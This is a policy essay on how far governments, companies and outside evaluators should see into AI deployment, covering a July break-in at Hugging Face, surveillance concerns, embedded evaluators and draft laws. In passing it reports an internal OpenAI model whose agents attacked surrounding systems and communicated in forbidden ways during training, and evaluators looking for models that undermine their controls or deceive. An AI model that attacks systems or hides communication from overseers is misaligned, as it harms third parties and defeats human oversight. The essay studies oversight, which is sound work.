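For four days in July, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, while OpenAI held the records that showed whose agents had done it. On July 16, an agency with authority over AI companies could have asked each company to check whether its systems had been in contact with Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have asked too, but the companies would not have had to answer.

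Governments are also well placed to warn victims. When Anthropic published its account, it was still trying to reach the third organization its models had attacked. A national cybersecurity agency is more likely than an AI company to know whom to call, and a hospital's staff may take its call more seriously than a stranger's email saying that an AI has obtained their passwords.

Secret intelligence matters most when the attacker is a person. Suppose the NSA knows which rented servers a foreign hacking group uses, and a provider's records show that an account on one of those servers has been asking about hospital networks. Neither has the other's information, so someone has to combine the two before anyone can warn the hospitals. Of all the arguments for visibility, this one comes closest to justifying government access to named prompts (level 5), but only for accounts that match the agency's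 intelligence, so the agency would not need to hold everyone else's prompts.

A state can also order a company to stop, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, officials used a drastic power with little information, and better test results might have led them to issue a narrower order or none. Supporters could fairly say that a government with such powers should at least be well informed when it uses them.

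### Models that nobody outside the company uses

The model that drove the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release. The review under Executive Order 14409 starts from a planned release, so it would not have covered that model, however willing OpenAI was to take part.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why regulators struggle to oversee internal deployment, which they define as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. When a company sells a model, regulators can learn about it from customers' complaints, researchers' tests, news reports and competitors' studies. They have none of these sources for a model that stays inside the company, so they cannot work out for themselves which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. To demand the right documents, a regulator needs to know that there is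 something to ask about. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

Internal models may also be more dangerous than the ones on sale. Companies often run them with fewer safeguards and let them read private code, change software or start training other models. OpenAI later found that, in the kind of test that led to the break-in, a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. An official who tested only the public version could therefore miss how differently the model behaved in the laboratory.

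Inspections of an internal model are also hard to time, because the model has no release date and the company can keep retraining it and connecting it to new systems. OpenAI found that forbidden communication between agents increased during a training run that contributed to the model, so a single test on one day could have missed it.

In other industries, regulators have visibility before a product goes on sale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit plans and results to regulators before and during trials. California and New York have introduced more limited requirements for AI. Kwon and Casper report that both states' laws require quarterly summaries of internal use and reports of incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law provides for independent verification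 of what companies report.

If governments need to see how AI is used in order to govern it, they need test results for unreleased models, a list of the important internal systems and who can use them, incident reports, and summaries of use. These are levels 1 to 4, applied to the company's own staff and software. The argument does not apply to customers, such as the hospital's tester.

### Amodei's proposals

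Amodei called for stronger measures over the course of 2026. In June he asked for compulsory testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Companies would also have to report serious incidents promptly. After the Hugging Face break-in, he argued for slowing down development as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

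Amodei's latest plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on November 30 and sets out five principles for legislation. The table draws on two accounts of the plan, Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026) and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The last column gives the levels of visibility each principle would need if the results went to the government.

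| Principle | What it involves | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses a model when it starts developing it and before using it internally | 1 |
| Testing and auditing | A federal agency or a licensed outside body checks the models, and simulated attacks test how well the company guards them against theft | 1 |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent people with "employee-like access" verify the company's safety practices | 1 and 3 |
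| Speed limits | Rules prevent models from rapidly improving their own successors without human guidance | 1 and 4, for internal use |
| Pacing | The government blocks development of models that pass set thresholds of ability without matching gains in safety | 1 |

Evaluators inside the companies would do the most to fix what went wrong in July, because they could look at logs before anyone had recognized an incident. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Without such evaluators, he wrote in November, "it is difficult for the public to trust what AI companies say". How much evaluators would learn about customers depends on which records an ordinary employee can open.

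The most severe proposal is to let the government block models. In June, Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and guard it against political favoritism. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic showed lawmakers in October would let the government block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model that could find a flaw in remote-login software used by thousands of hospitals might well meet that threshold, though one that might help someone rob a single hospital probably would not.

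Amodei has an obvious interest in the outcome. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when he published the November essay, and a large company can absorb the cost of audits more easily than a small one. But some of his proposals would also hurt Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted a comfortable regulator would be unlikely to ask for either.

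### The reply to the surveillance worry

Supporters of these measures can respond to the fear of surveillance by pointing out that none of them requires identifying the person who typed a prompt. A test score describes a model, an audit describes a company's security, and an incident report describes a failure. Existing law governs how investigators can get a user's records, and a testing program does not change that law.

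The first half of this answer is largely right about the proposals above. The main exception is a report about a human attacker, which will often have to identify an account. The second half is weaker, and Amodei does not rely on it. He wrote in June that existing legal and constitutional protections "are not fully equipped" for what AI could do in the wrong hands. His example is that agencies can buy data Americans share with private companies and search it in bulk for surveillance and law enforcement. AI makes such searches far more revealing, so he wants Congress to close that loophole. He also worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

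The answer also covers only the user-data route, not the tools route. The testing plan in Amodei's June essay would limit the government's reasons for blocking a model, but not what the testing agency may do with the model.

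## The case that visibility will strengthen state surveillance

Supporters of more visibility point out that almost none of their proposals would identify the person who typed a prompt. Critics reply that a rule's initial requirements are a poor guide to how officials will eventually use the information. Civil-liberties groups fear that security powers will spread to other uses and that secrecy will hide the spread. Critics of executive power worry that officials who see models first can reward their friends and punish their opponents. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, shares some of these fears but mostly wants the federal government not to interfere with the AI industry.

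### Government use of AI and government oversight of AI

Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, testified on June 4, 2026, at the same hearing as Meserole. Most of what he wrote about surveillance in his *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026) concerns what agencies do with AI. Like Amodei, he worries about agencies using AI to search the data they buy about Americans. Before smartphones, people had much of their privacy because tracking one person took a lot of work. AI removes most of that work. A language model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their visits to the mosque's website, their reactions to its posts and their phone's location during services. Officials could run such a search without probable cause, and they might not check the answer.

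None of this shows that overseeing AI companies leads to surveillance. An agency could put together the same portrait with a commercial model and purchased data, without testing a new model or reading a provider's incident report. Guariglia never mentions records of AI use. He also grants that models built to find flaws in critical infrastructure pose less risk to privacy than general-purpose models that compile information on citizens.

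He discusses oversight only in a short final section, where he argues that companies should be able to release models without permission and that the government can deal with the security risks by hardening its own systems. This is an objection to licensing, and it doesn't apply to a testing program that cannot block releases. Hardening federal computers would also do little to protect a rural hospital, although he wants the government to help critical systems install updates sooner.

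His testimony is indirectly relevant to oversight because he explains why any store of personal records is more dangerous than it used to be. An agency might once have left a file of names, prompts and incident reports unread in an archive, but a model can now search it in an afternoon, along with everything else the agency holds.

### Five links from oversight to surveillance

The civil-liberties argument works as a chain, although the critics tend to discuss its links separately. The table follows the hospital's tester along it.

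| Link | What would happen to the tester | Documented or predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The provider records the tester's name, photo ID and prompts | Documented for vetted users, predicted for ordinary customers |
| Retention | The provider keeps the records after the job ends | Documented |
| Sharing | A false alarm sends some of them to a federal agency | Documented for police demands and one customer list, predicted for routine reports on users |
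| New use | Officials search them for reasons unrelated to hacking | Documented for older surveillance data, predicted for AI records |
| Weak correction | The tester never finds out, or cannot get a court to hear the case | Documented for secret surveillance and, in part, for the new federal review |

Anthropic and OpenAI already check the identities of people who want their less restricted models, and the June directive on foreign nationals gave them a reason to check their other users too. According to Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*, EFF warns that the special rules for children in a Senate bill on AI and minors would push platforms to collect government IDs or face scans from all users to find out who is a child. In both cases, the wider collection is still a prediction.

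Data retention is easier to document. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes one case in which a provider may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the safety classifier's scores for seven. A mistaken flag could therefore stay on record for years after the job that caused it ended. But companies set these periods largely for their own purposes and would keep much of this data without government oversight, so critics can blame oversight only for any retention it adds.

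EFF (2025) reports that law enforcement already demands user data from chatbot companies. It tells the companies to prepare for orders like those that have required search engines to identify everyone who typed a given phrase. Such demands come through legal process, whether or not an oversight scheme exists. Oversight could add a second route, in which providers routinely report to officials without a judge's approval. OpenAI shared its list of GPT-5.6 preview customers this way, and Anthropic will send its promised misuse notices the same way.

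The evidence that agencies put data to new uses comes from older programs. Congress wrote Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act so that the NSA could collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The NSA also picks up Americans' messages this way, and Guariglia notes that the FBI has searched the messages of at least several thousand Americans without a warrant. Agencies now use AI to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026). These cases make the prediction plausible, but they do not show how likely it is, because none of them involves records gathered to oversee AI.

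Outsiders may struggle to notice if something goes wrong. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) points out that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The public also cannot obtain the tests or their results through freedom of information requests. Hickok, who runs a policy center on AI and digital rights, also cites news reports that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

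Courts have been reluctant to help people who only suspect that someone is watching them. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) describes two Supreme Court cases. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court turned away people who objected to the Army's gathering of data on civilians, because feeling deterred from speaking was not a specific enough harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court relied on *Laird* to dismiss a challenge to NSA surveillance. A plaintiff generally has to show that an agency has collected their communications or is about to, which secrecy makes very hard. Congress could change the rules, but this summer's debate on renewing Section 702 ended in political gridlock, according to *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat* (Brown, 2026).

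The five steps are uncertain but not independent, because once a company has kept a record, it is much easier to share and reuse. This makes the forecast stronger than five uncertain steps in a row would usually make it. The chain is also easy to break early, because nobody can pass on the tester's prompts if the provider deletes them. Test results (level 1) never enter the chain, since they contain nobody's records. The argument therefore counts mainly against giving officials access lists, reports that name accounts, and prompts (levels 2, 3 and 5). It counts somewhat against combined statistics (level 4), because a provider has to sort everyone's requests to produce them.

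### Users who stop asking

Visibility could cause harm before any official misuses a record. A security researcher who thinks the government can read prompts may avoid the best tool for the job, and a journalist may decide not to ask a model whether a phone shows signs of spyware. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and EFF predicts it for AI. Christakis (2026) writes in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that uncertainty about confidentiality already causes this harm. He writes that some users censor themselves or avoid the most valuable uses, while others reveal too much because they wrongly assume that nobody will look.

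Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed the agency's online surveillance in June 2013, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure such effects. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) compared Google searches in 11 countries before and after the news, using 282 terms that independent raters had rated for sensitivity. Penney reports that they found a 5% fall in searches for sensitive terms. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, described a small but definite change in the United States, where searches that might interest the government dipped while searches in general kept growing. The post called Twitter users' summary of the study, that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, "a wild exaggeration".

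Penney found a larger effect on Wikipedia. He used a list of Department of Homeland Security keywords to choose 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by nearly a fifth after the disclosures, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. He then fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, to separate a sudden drop from a gradual change. The sudden drop was between a quarter and a third, depending on whether he included the Hamas article, whose readership had jumped during two conflicts in Gaza.

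Overall traffic to English Wikipedia also fell 15% that June. If this decline affected the terrorism articles equally, the surveillance news could explain about 10 percentage points of their drop. Views of articles on domestic security agencies, infrastructure and popular subjects such as *Game of Thrones* showed no statistically significant drop, which supports Penney's explanation.

Penney's findings call for caution. He could not have a true control group, because anyone might have heard the news. His evidence for a lasting decline also depends on leaving out the Hamas article; with it included, the long-term trend did not change significantly. And the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism that spring, in which case readership would have fallen somewhat by summer anyway.

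Surveys have found similar effects. The Pew Research Center (2015) surveyed Americans nearly two years after the first disclosures. According to a news report reprinted by Strategic Study India (2016), 87% of adults had heard of the disclosures. About a third of those people had changed how they used the internet or phone, and 13% had avoided certain terms online. People may exaggerate such changes in surveys, but the search and Wikipedia data do not rely on self-reports.

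Together these results suggest that some people avoid sensitive subjects when surveillance is in the headlines. They are weaker evidence about the hospital's tester, who has shown a provider a photo ID and already expects monitoring. The tester may mind monitoring less than a casual reader would, or may mind it more, having promised the hospital confidentiality. Comparing testers' use of a model before and after its provider changed its monitoring would give better evidence. If testers did leave, some would probably switch to open-weight models. Officials would then see less of what they do, and the hospital would get a test done with a weaker model.

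### Officials who choose the customers

Officials can also abuse visibility without reading any prompts. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now runs a de facto licensing system, in which officials set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it early and affect when everyone else can have it. He thinks the administration's steps created this system together, though no single step did. In his view, the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so later cooperation was voluntary in name only.

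Conner worries about what a president could do with this in secret. He writes that the administration could "hypothetically" make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The Republicans could then use a cyber-capable model to repair their own systems first or look for holes in the Democrats'. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting a rival release its own, perhaps a rival in which the president's family has invested. Conner does not cite a case in which officials chose a partner for political reasons.

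Officials have tried to influence who gets access. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House cited security in opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. Anthropic added 150 organizations in June, so the objection either did not last or did not bind the company. Without published criteria, an outsider cannot tell whether a decision about access was made for security or as a favor.

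Favoritism could make surveillance easier, because a company that needs officials' goodwill to launch its next model will find it harder to refuse when they ask for a customer's records. EFF argues that the Pentagon sanctioned Anthropic in retaliation for refusing to let the military use its models to spy on Americans. A court has provisionally blocked the sanctions.

Conner wants officials to have some visibility and some power to act. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and outside review. He objects to one person holding this power under unpublished rules.

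### Where David Sacks agrees

Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In May, responding to a papal encyclical on AI, he asked how to stop governments with sweeping power over AI from using it "to censor, surveil, and control citizens", according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Warns Against Big Government Control Over AI* (2026). A civil-liberties lawyer might raise the same concern. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks helped persuade Trump the same month not to sign a draft order on testing advanced models.

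Sacks also expects small powers to grow. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) describes his fear that an industry body's voluntary standards would become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar prediction in May about giving the NSA an early look at models, warning that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked". In June, officials stepped in over three models within weeks of an order that disclaimed any licensing system, which gave that prediction some support.

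But most of Sacks's case has little to do with surveillance. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he argues that America should win the AI race as it "won the internet", through "permissionless innovation" with targeted safeguards, and that approval procedures would let China catch up. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he described fears about AI as "becoming a panic". Civil-liberties groups, by contrast, want firm rules for both companies and the state. In September the ACLU (2026) opposed a provision that would have let companies seek waivers from financial regulators' rules, including rules on privacy and civil rights, for AI experiments.

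Sacks and EFF disagreed most clearly over the export controls. According to Lawfare, Sacks defended them as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. EFF called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse" and especially suspect when the government imposes them without clear standards. Sacks can consistently oppose routine approval and still accept an emergency order. But Conner and EFF most fear an emergency power without published criteria, so he is an unreliable ally for them.

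### The data stays with the companies

If critics persuaded Congress to deny officials any view of deployment, the provider would still have the tester's photo ID and might still have the prompts, and police could still seek them with a warrant. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that six leading American companies feed users' conversations back into their models, in some cases without letting people opt out. Refusing visibility would prevent routine reporting to officials and reduce their leverage over companies, but it would leave data collection and retention much as they are. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, made a related point when he replied to Sacks by asking whether "unelected private companies" did not already have the ability to censor, surveil and control citizens.

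Critics reasonably reply that a company can misuse the tester's records or lose them to a thief, but it cannot arrest or deport anyone, and it usually cannot combine its records with tax files and intercepted calls. Moving data from a company to a government can therefore make it more dangerous, even if the amount of data stays the same.

Refusal would also leave nobody outside the companies able to spot the next escape from a test environment, or a model that hospitals should prepare for, and this answer does not address that problem. Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos Preview, but the next developer might choose differently. An essay about that decision from Duke Deep Tech, at Duke University, argues that depending on companies to protect people voluntarily is "a fundamental failure of governments".

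Few of these critics would refuse the government all visibility. EFF accepts that the cyber risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation, and Sacks favors targeted safeguards. Hickok objects mainly to putting an intelligence agency in charge. She would have preferred a public standard for model evaluation, based on the work that CAISI, a civilian body, was already doing.

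## The case for dividing oversight among companies, evaluators and civilian agencies

Hickok's complaint that the government put the wrong agency in charge leads to a third view. Its supporters accept that someone outside the AI companies has to watch cyber-capable models, but they don't want a single security agency to do it all. They would divide the work among the companies, civilian agencies and independent evaluators, which are organizations outside both the company and the government that test a model or inspect its developer.

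### Secrecy and expertise

Anton Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* argues in detail for dividing oversight among companies, evaluators and civilian agencies. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, believes governments will take tighter control of frontier AI whatever their critics say, because the dangers are real and officials arguably have a duty to respond. He expects that control to grow with each scare, as officials impose a drastic measure and critics persuade them to withdraw only part of it.

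Leicht argues that classification makes these steps hard to reverse. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's benchmark for new models is secret. Only people with security clearances can study it, so only they get practice at applying it. When officials next ask who should examine a new model, the intelligence agencies can answer that nobody else has the experience, and they receive more work and more secrets. Anyone who doubts them needs a clearance and a secure room to check. Leicht also expects the agencies to gain informal power from seeing models first. An agency with no authority to block a model could still delay it by testing slowly or giving alarming briefings.

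His remedy is to build expertise elsewhere before that happens. He thinks a market of outside evaluators can grow faster than the government's capacity. If those evaluators become better than the NSA at testing models, he argues, the agency will lose its best argument for taking over. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved because Congress can still correct them. He also favorably cites the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence but does not regulate airlines. A similar body for AI could have demanded OpenAI's logs in July without gaining any say over what OpenAI released.

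Events in 2026 fit this theory only in part. CAISI had seemed nearly defunct before officials brought it back into the work. Leicht takes this as a sign that a competent civilian body can keep its role. The year's most drastic step, the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came from the Commerce Department, not an intelligence agency. Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive had taken the jailbreak findings to the treasury secretary, and that the whole scramble lasted about 24 hours. Civilian officials can evidently also act hastily and in private, so moving the work out of the NSA would not be enough.

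Leicht's claim about the evaluators' growth is better supported. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, according to Rasser. But METR reported two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed the group's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An intelligence agency could still cite such incidents as a reason to keep the most dangerous models away from small nonprofits.

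### Four possible holders

The company, evaluators, a civilian regulator or an intelligence agency could hold the information. The table compares them on what they see, who pays them, who can stop them from disclosing what they learn, and whether the state can force them to hand it over. The numbers refer to the five levels of visibility, from test results (1) to named prompts (5).

| Holder | What it sees | Who pays | Who can silence it | Can the state get what it learned? |
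|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Up to all five levels, for its own models | Customers and investors | Its own managers | Yes, through legal process or because the company volunteers it |
| Independent evaluators | So far, mostly 1 and 3 | Donors, the company, or both | The company, by redacting reports or ending access | Yes, through legal process |
| A civilian regulator | Whatever its statute lets it demand | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Its political superiors, unless a statute protects it | The state already has it, and other agencies can ask for it |
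| An intelligence agency (the NSA) | 1 and some of 2, plus its own intelligence | Taxpayers | The president, and officials who classify its work | A security agency already has it |

### The company watches and passes on threats

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan from April, comes closest to leaving oversight to companies. The fourth of its five pillars concerns "visibility and control in deployment". Customers who want a less restricted model must prove their identity, make legal promises about how they will use it, report abuse and accept monitoring. OpenAI also reviews activity after the fact and checks possible misuse against "trusted intelligence sources" to find known attackers or stolen accounts.

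OpenAI can respond to suspicious activity without telling the government. If the hospital's tester triggers an alarm, OpenAI could ask the tester to log in again, limit what the account can do, move it to a lower tier or close it. If the tester's firm then shows its contract with the hospital, the matter can end there. Of the four arrangements, this one gives a false alarm the best chance of being resolved without a government record.

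The second pillar of OpenAI's plan calls for faster exchange of information about attackers, including their servers, tools, targets and ways of getting around safeguards. OpenAI suggests that the government lead a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share this information and quickly apply fixes. The plan does not specify which agency would run the hub, how long it would keep the data or what else it could use the data for. Sharing in real time would also leave less time to correct mistakes, so an alert about the tester's account could reach an agency and several competitors before anyone had phoned the firm.

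OpenAI has good reasons to want a hub. It concedes that no single company can see everything attackers do, because they use several models and accounts at once. But a hub can only share information about problems that a company has noticed, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators could catch what a company's staff miss if they have enough access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff run a model, and an evaluator can check these only from inside the company.

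Anthropic has given evaluators more access than OpenAI has. In October it gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as employee-like and explains that some safety evidence would help attackers or competitors if the company published it, so Anthropic shows it to outsiders who can publish conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto those conclusions. It can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive details.

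Anthropic has already used that power to redact, in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and list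 the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, then wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and pointing out that the company could show the material privately to a committee while still keeping it from competitors.

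That dispute is about the speed of research, but the same difficulty would be more serious in a report on hacking. An evaluator who found that a model could exploit an unfixed flaw in hospital software should not publish the flaw. If the evaluator has the right to announce a redaction, the company can't pass off a trimmed report as complete, but readers still can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. Someone other than the company and the evaluator would have to read the full version, and this could be a legislative committee or a civilian regulator.

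### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The program that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

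The evaluators in OpenAI's program have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will check the quality of the tests OpenAI itself uses to look for problems such as deception. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the program as a whole but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

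Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI can request redactions, but the unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The model that drove the Hugging Face break-in was one of these internal models. If Transluce found similar behavior in another, the board's committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not tell the public.

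Apollo Research has a different restriction. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. These terms protect Apollo's conclusions fairly well but employees' warnings less well, because an engineer's account may be impossible to confirm without OpenAI's help. Leicht's proposal to strengthen whistleblower protections would partly make up for this.

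### Independence, money and customers

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its research assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models. Transluce is also working unpaid, while OpenAI covers the computing costs. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see. Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. An evaluation business built up jointly with Anthropic will have trouble meeting that standard when it evaluates Anthropic.

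An evaluator can lose its independence through social ties as well as gifts. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be one, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared center which also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors when he proposed them, but the comparison fails in an important respect, because a bank cannot make a government supervisor leave. METR once explained, in a notice titled *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

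Gyges is right about authority, but a check can be useful without authority. METR publicly disclosed how much Anthropic had cut, and within a month a legislator asked for the missing pages. Public embarrassment gives a company some reason to behave, though less than a law would.

The evaluators' present work also leaves out most of what governments want to know about deployment. OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use, and METR's October assessment concerned Anthropic's research. None of this work is meant to find criminals among the customers or to check whether a security firm really has a hospital's permission. This helps protect privacy, because evaluators who never open customers' prompts cannot leak them. It also means that evaluators can replace an intelligence agency in testing models, but not yet in warning about human attackers.

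If evaluators began to read customers' prompts, investigators could look for them in the evaluators' files too. A confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would not protect those files from a subpoena or a warrant. An evaluator could limit the danger by reading records on the company's systems and keeping no copies.

### The auditors in the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is meant to spread outside checks across the industry. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which could mean very different arrangements. OpenAI presents its November program as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

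Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They must form internal safety teams by the same date, but minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, but financial auditors are bound by a body of law that AI auditing does not have yet.

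### A civilian regulator

A regulator with statutory powers would not need a company's permission to examine its models. The UK lacks such a regulator. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. In the same month, Amodei offered METR employee-like access. When access is voluntary, a company can choose its evaluators and later withdraw their access.

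*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, none of which was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Leicht supported the bill in August, partly because it gives outside evaluators a formal role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities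 grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The FRONTIER Act is closest to Leicht's plan. The SAFE AI draft better answers Gyges's objection, because a company could not dismiss a government evaluator. But it would also put a public official in the building where the company keeps its customers' records, so the draft would need to state which of those records the official may open.

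All three proposals rely on the department that forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, would protect a new agency from politicians and industry by giving its leaders fixed, staggered terms, funding it through Congress instead of industry fees, setting conflict-of-interest rules, using several competing evaluators and making findings public. The agency would have 30 days to review a model before release and 72 hours to check an urgent claim about a model it had already tested. An emergency order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days.

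Rasser would also give officials milder options than a shutdown, such as requiring a patch for a narrow jailbreak or limiting access to a model that gave attackers moderate help. In June, these options might have spared thousands of customers. But another option is "enhanced logging", so a civilian regulator worried about hacking could order a provider to keep more records of what its users do. The hospital's tester might keep access to the model while the provider stores a longer record of the tester's prompts.

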